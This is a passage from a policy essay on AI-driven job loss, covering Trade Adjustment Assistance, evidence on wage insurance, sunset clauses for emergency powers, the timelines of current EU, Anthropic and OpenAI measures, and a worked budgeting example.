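If money depends on the cause of a layoff, people have reasons to misreport the cause. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* (2026) describes a New Jersey bill that would require 90 days' notice when an employer lays off more than 25 people because of AI, with penalties of up to $3,000 for each worker. An employer could avoid this requirement by laying off only 25 people, or by calling the layoffs a reorganisation. If workers laid off because of AI got better benefits, employers would instead have a reason to blame AI, since doing so would help departing staff at no cost to themselves. If the rules relied on a list of occupations, employers could also change job titles to move people onto or off it.

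An occupation's total employment can also hide losses among some of its workers. For example, a list based on the size of each occupation would leave out young programmers, whose employment has fallen while that of developers as a whole has not. Occupation-level data are therefore safer for deciding where to offer early advice and training than for deciding who receives payments. If the data are used only for advice and training, a false alarm wastes some training places, and a missed signal doesn't leave anyone without an income.

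### Sixty years of Trade Adjustment Assistance

The United States has already tried helping people according to why they lost their jobs. From 1962, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered extra income and free training to workers who could show that they had lost their jobs because of imports. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) describes how the eligibility rules undermined the program.

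In the first six years of US Trade Adjustment Assistance, officials rejected all 26 applications. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and in 1980 officials approved nearly 700,000 workers. Under the Reagan administration, the approval rate then fell from 81% to below 15%. Between 2004 and 2006, the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, although the China shock may have eliminated as many as 2 million jobs. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022. Leibenluft concludes that its designers focused more on excluding workers who shouldn't get help than on reaching those who should.

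Economists disagree about whether TAA helped the people it did reach:

| | Schochet and colleagues | Hyman |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Similar laid-off factory workers nearby who were not eligible for TAA | Workers whose cases went to stricter officials |
| Followed for | 4 years | 10 years |
| Effect on earnings | $3,300 lower in the fourth year | $50,000 higher over the ten years |

*Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) examined workers in 26 states who lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006. Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education or training, compared with six for the comparison group. Only 37% of those who trained for an occupation were working in it later. According to Leibenluft, the evaluation estimated an overall net loss to society of $53,802 per participant.

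*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, by the economist Benjamin Hyman, studies 300,000 workers whose applications were handled by Department of Labor investigators. Some investigators approved many more cases than others, and cases were assigned close to randomly, so comparing workers who got lenient investigators with those who got strict ones is almost like an experiment. Approved workers earned more over the following decade, even though trainees gave up about $10,000 while they studied.

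Follow-up length probably can't explain the whole disagreement. Schochet and colleagues found that participants did worst in the first two years and then narrowed the gap, while Hyman found gains that faded over time. The comparison groups probably matter more. Participants may have chosen TAA because they expected more trouble finding work, and matching on age, industry and location can't fully correct for that. When Schochet and colleagues compared participants with people who had used up their ordinary benefits, TAA had a positive effect on employment and no effect on earnings. Many trainees also finished their courses during the Great Recession.

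Hyman's method deals with this problem better, so its result deserves more weight. But it measures the benefit for borderline cases, where approval depended on the choice of investigator, and is less informative about workers whom any investigator would have approved. TAA also trained people for jobs that mostly still existed when they finished. If AI improves at the jobs people are retraining for, the gains could be smaller.

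### Wage insurance

Wage insurance has the most encouraging evidence. It tops up people's wages if they take a worse-paid job, instead of paying them while they are out of work. Under TAA, workers aged 50 or over could get half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, so researchers could compare people just above and just below the age limit.

NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) summarises this comparison by Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, and over four years they earned about $18,000 more, a gain of 26%. They found work sooner, so they paid more tax and claimed less in unemployment benefits, which more than covered the cost of the scheme. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, reports that the sample included 76,500 workers from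 about 1,000 firms.

*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) found that wage insurance in Virginia may have had about the same long-run effect as retraining, without requiring a year of study. The effect on employment had disappeared by the fourth year, so wage insurance seems to speed up the return to work without changing who eventually returns. Earlier trials in Canada and Germany had less encouraging results.

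A two-year wage insurance scheme replaces little of a lasting loss. Someone whose pay falls from $45,000 to $35,000 would get $5,000 a year, or $10,000 in all. If the gap lasted twenty years, the insurance would cover 5% of the worker's $200,000 loss. The scheme also capped payments at about $10,000, which would have replaced less than a month of lost pay for Kinder's engineer. Larger payments over a longer period might help more, but they would cost more, and the evidence that the scheme pays for itself comes from the two-year version.

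Leibenluft's and Kinder's positions both allow for generous help to anyone who has lost a job, although the two seem to disagree about who should get help. Leibenluft wants most support to go to all displaced workers, whatever the cause, because officials can't separate AI layoffs from others quickly or fairly. Kinder argues against universal payments because they would also go to people who still have jobs. A cheque large enough to replace a consultant's salary might lead hospital cleaners to quit, while a small one would do little for the consultant.

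Ordinary unemployment insurance could deliver help to workers who lose their jobs, and The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* prefers it to new schemes because it already exists in every state. Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that the program was designed to replace income for a short time, not to carry people through a structural change in the economy. A reasonable compromise is to use unemployment insurance for the first months and wage insurance after that, regardless of why the job disappeared.

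### When temporary powers stay

Governments can also make the opposite mistake. AI-driven attacks or unrest might lead them to monitor networks more closely or take control of private computer systems, and those powers could outlast the danger. The usual safeguard is a sunset clause, which ends a measure on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Some well-known cases had very different results:

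| Measure | Original limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| British income tax, 1842 | Three years | Parliament still renews it every year |
| British terrorism powers, 1974 | Six months | Parliament kept renewing them until a permanent law replaced them in 2000 |
| US Patriot Act, 16 surveillance provisions, 2001 | End of 2005 | Congress made 14 permanent in 2006, and the other two expired in 2020 |
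| French state of emergency, November 2015 | 12 days | Parliament extended it six times, until November 2017, then moved several of the powers into ordinary law |
| UK Coronavirus Act, 2020 | Two years | Most of the temporary powers expired on time |

Sunset clauses seem to work best when everyone can tell that the emergency is over. By March 2022, few British politicians wanted to keep the pandemic powers. The threat of terrorism has no such clear end, so each renewal of counterterrorism powers was easier to justify than the risk of letting them lapse just before an attack. A prolonged disruption from AI would be more like terrorism in this respect. These are famous cases, though, and may not be representative, because people forget powers that quietly expired.

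A sunset clause can improve a power even when it doesn't end it. One of the two remaining Patriot Act provisions had become the legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. It was due to expire in June 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme. Many members of Congress wouldn't renew it unchanged, so the law that renewed it also ended the bulk collection. Without a deadline, the programme's supporters could have kept it going by waiting.

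When the length of a disruption is unknown, lawmakers should design policies around what happens if the legislature does nothing. Income support should continue by default while the condition that justified it lasts, because stopping too early is usually worse than stopping too late. Emergency powers should expire by default, because never ending them is the worse mistake. Tying these powers to a measured condition, such as an official threat level, would be a poor safeguard because the government that wants to keep them often controls the measurement.

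Benefits still need an occasional review, because a badly chosen trigger could stay in place for decades. Congress could review the trigger every five years and let payments continue if it failed to agree on changes. Letting payments continue by default would have avoided all five gaps after 2008.

### How long would current AI measures last?

Most recent AI measures either delay something by a fixed time or would start under conditions that nobody has fully specified.

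| Measure | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk AI | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products | No end date |
| Anthropic's training delay | November 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest |
| Anthropic's pause on general release of new frontier models | Already in force | When its misuse filters improve |
| Anthropic's proposed larger benefits | Around 10% unemployment | When the labour market recovers, if it does |
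| OpenAI's proposed safety nets | When disruption from AI passes set thresholds | Not given |

The EU's AI Act imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on AI used in areas like hiring and credit. These duties were due to start in August 2026, with an extra year for AI built into regulated products. An amendment moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The European Commission had proposed starting the duties once technical standards were ready, with those dates as the latest possible, but the final law sets fixed dates. Companies now know when they have to comply, but if the standards are late again, lawmakers will have to choose between enforcing unclear duties and postponing them again. Over a sixteen-month delay, the length of task that models can complete would grow about twentyfold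 at the rate METR measured.

Anthropic's delay is much shorter. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while continuing smaller-scale research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Six weeks may be enough to fix a known security weakness, but it does almost nothing for institutions that need years to adapt. Anthropic's pause on releases ends when a condition is met rather than on a set date, which is better suited to a disruption of unknown length, but Anthropic itself decides when the condition is met.

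The proposals about jobs give more weight to duration. In June, Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework with three tiers of response, triggered mainly by the unemployment rate. At about 5%, governments would prepare, for example with wage insurance and training grants. At about 10%, they would expand unemployment benefits and might regulate how fast firms replace workers. If unemployment rose above historical peaks, they would need to provide long-term income support, possibly funded by new taxes.

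These thresholds are high for slow disruption. If unemployment started at 4% and rose by 0.4 percentage points a year, it would take 15 years to reach 10%. The framework also recommends watching wages, underemployment and the share of people in the labour force, but it sets no thresholds for them.

The framework distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in the demand for workers, and warns that some measures for the first could make the second worse. Wage insurance, for example, ties income more closely to having a job. Nobody will know at the start which kind of disruption it is, so one especially useful idea in the framework is to move benefits gradually from a share of each person's old wage towards the same basic amount for everyone. For example, someone might receive $800 a week in the first year, $600 in the second and $500 in the third, approaching a floor of $400. The same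 rule would work whether the disruption turned out to be short or permanent.

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, from April 2026, proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption from AI passes "defined thresholds", but doesn't define them. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* supports the general idea but criticises OpenAI's suggestion of help for particular industries, because such help could repeat the narrow eligibility rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA).

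Anthropic and OpenAI both suggest that taxes on AI could help pay for support. Anthropic lists levies on AI use, measured by computing power or revenue, among options that need more research, and OpenAI proposes shifting taxes towards capital and gains from AI. A levy would raise more as AI spread, so funding could grow with the disruption. In 1974, Congress created a trust fund for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) that was similarly meant to grow with imports, but no administration ever put it into operation. An AI levy could fail to reach firms that replaced workers using models run abroad.

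### Dividing the effort

Some catastrophes are irreversible, which is a good reason to prioritize them. Similarly, OpenAI prepares in advance for a dangerous AI ability only if, among other criteria, the harm would be severe and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Most gradual job losses would not meet those criteria, so someone else has to prepare for them.

Some preparations help with both acute and prolonged disruptions. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND researcher Jackson (2026) argues that many futures lie between abundance and catastrophe, with frequent AI accidents that reduce the benefits. Jackson sees the ability to absorb accidents as a hedge because it is useful in most of those futures. The argument is about competition between countries and firms, but it also applies to public budgets.

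Suppose a government expects either a sudden AI-assisted attack on vital services or ten years of repeated job losses and software failures. It can spend money on three measures that cost the same. The numbers are invented and stand for units of harm avoided.

| Measure | If the attack happens | If the ten-year disruption happens |
|---|---|---|
| Testing AI models for dangerous abilities | 100 | 0 |
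| Wage insurance | 0 | 30 |
| Permanent teams to repair public computer systems | 50 | 20 |

Let p be the chance of the attack. On average, testing avoids 100p units of harm, wage insurance avoids 30(1 − p), and repair teams avoid 50p + 20(1 − p). If p is 20%, these come to 20, 24 and 26, so repair teams are the best choice. Repair teams help whether or not the attack happens, but if the government can afford only one measure, they are the best choice only when p is between about 17% and 29%. Below that range wage insurance is better, and above it testing is.

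The result changes if the government can afford two purchases. Suppose that buying the same measure a second time avoids half as much harm as the first time. Then the repair teams are one of the two best purchases whatever the value of p, so a government could fund them without knowing how likely the attack is. It would need to estimate p only to choose the other purchase. The teams would have to be large enough to avoid exhaustion, though, or they would be of little use if an attack came after years of constant repairs.

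A government that cares much more about catastrophe can give it more weight in the calculation. If testing avoids 1,000 units of harm in an attack instead of 100, and p is still 20%, testing should get the first three rounds of money, which would avoid an expected 200, 100 and 50 units of harm. A fourth round of testing would avoid only 25, so that round should go to the repair teams, which would avoid 26. Testing should get the fifth round, and wage insurance, at 24, the sixth. If the attack is likely to come before the teams are trained, their expected benefit should be reduced. Given Ord's wide range of dates for transformative AI, there is a good chance that the teams would be ready in time.
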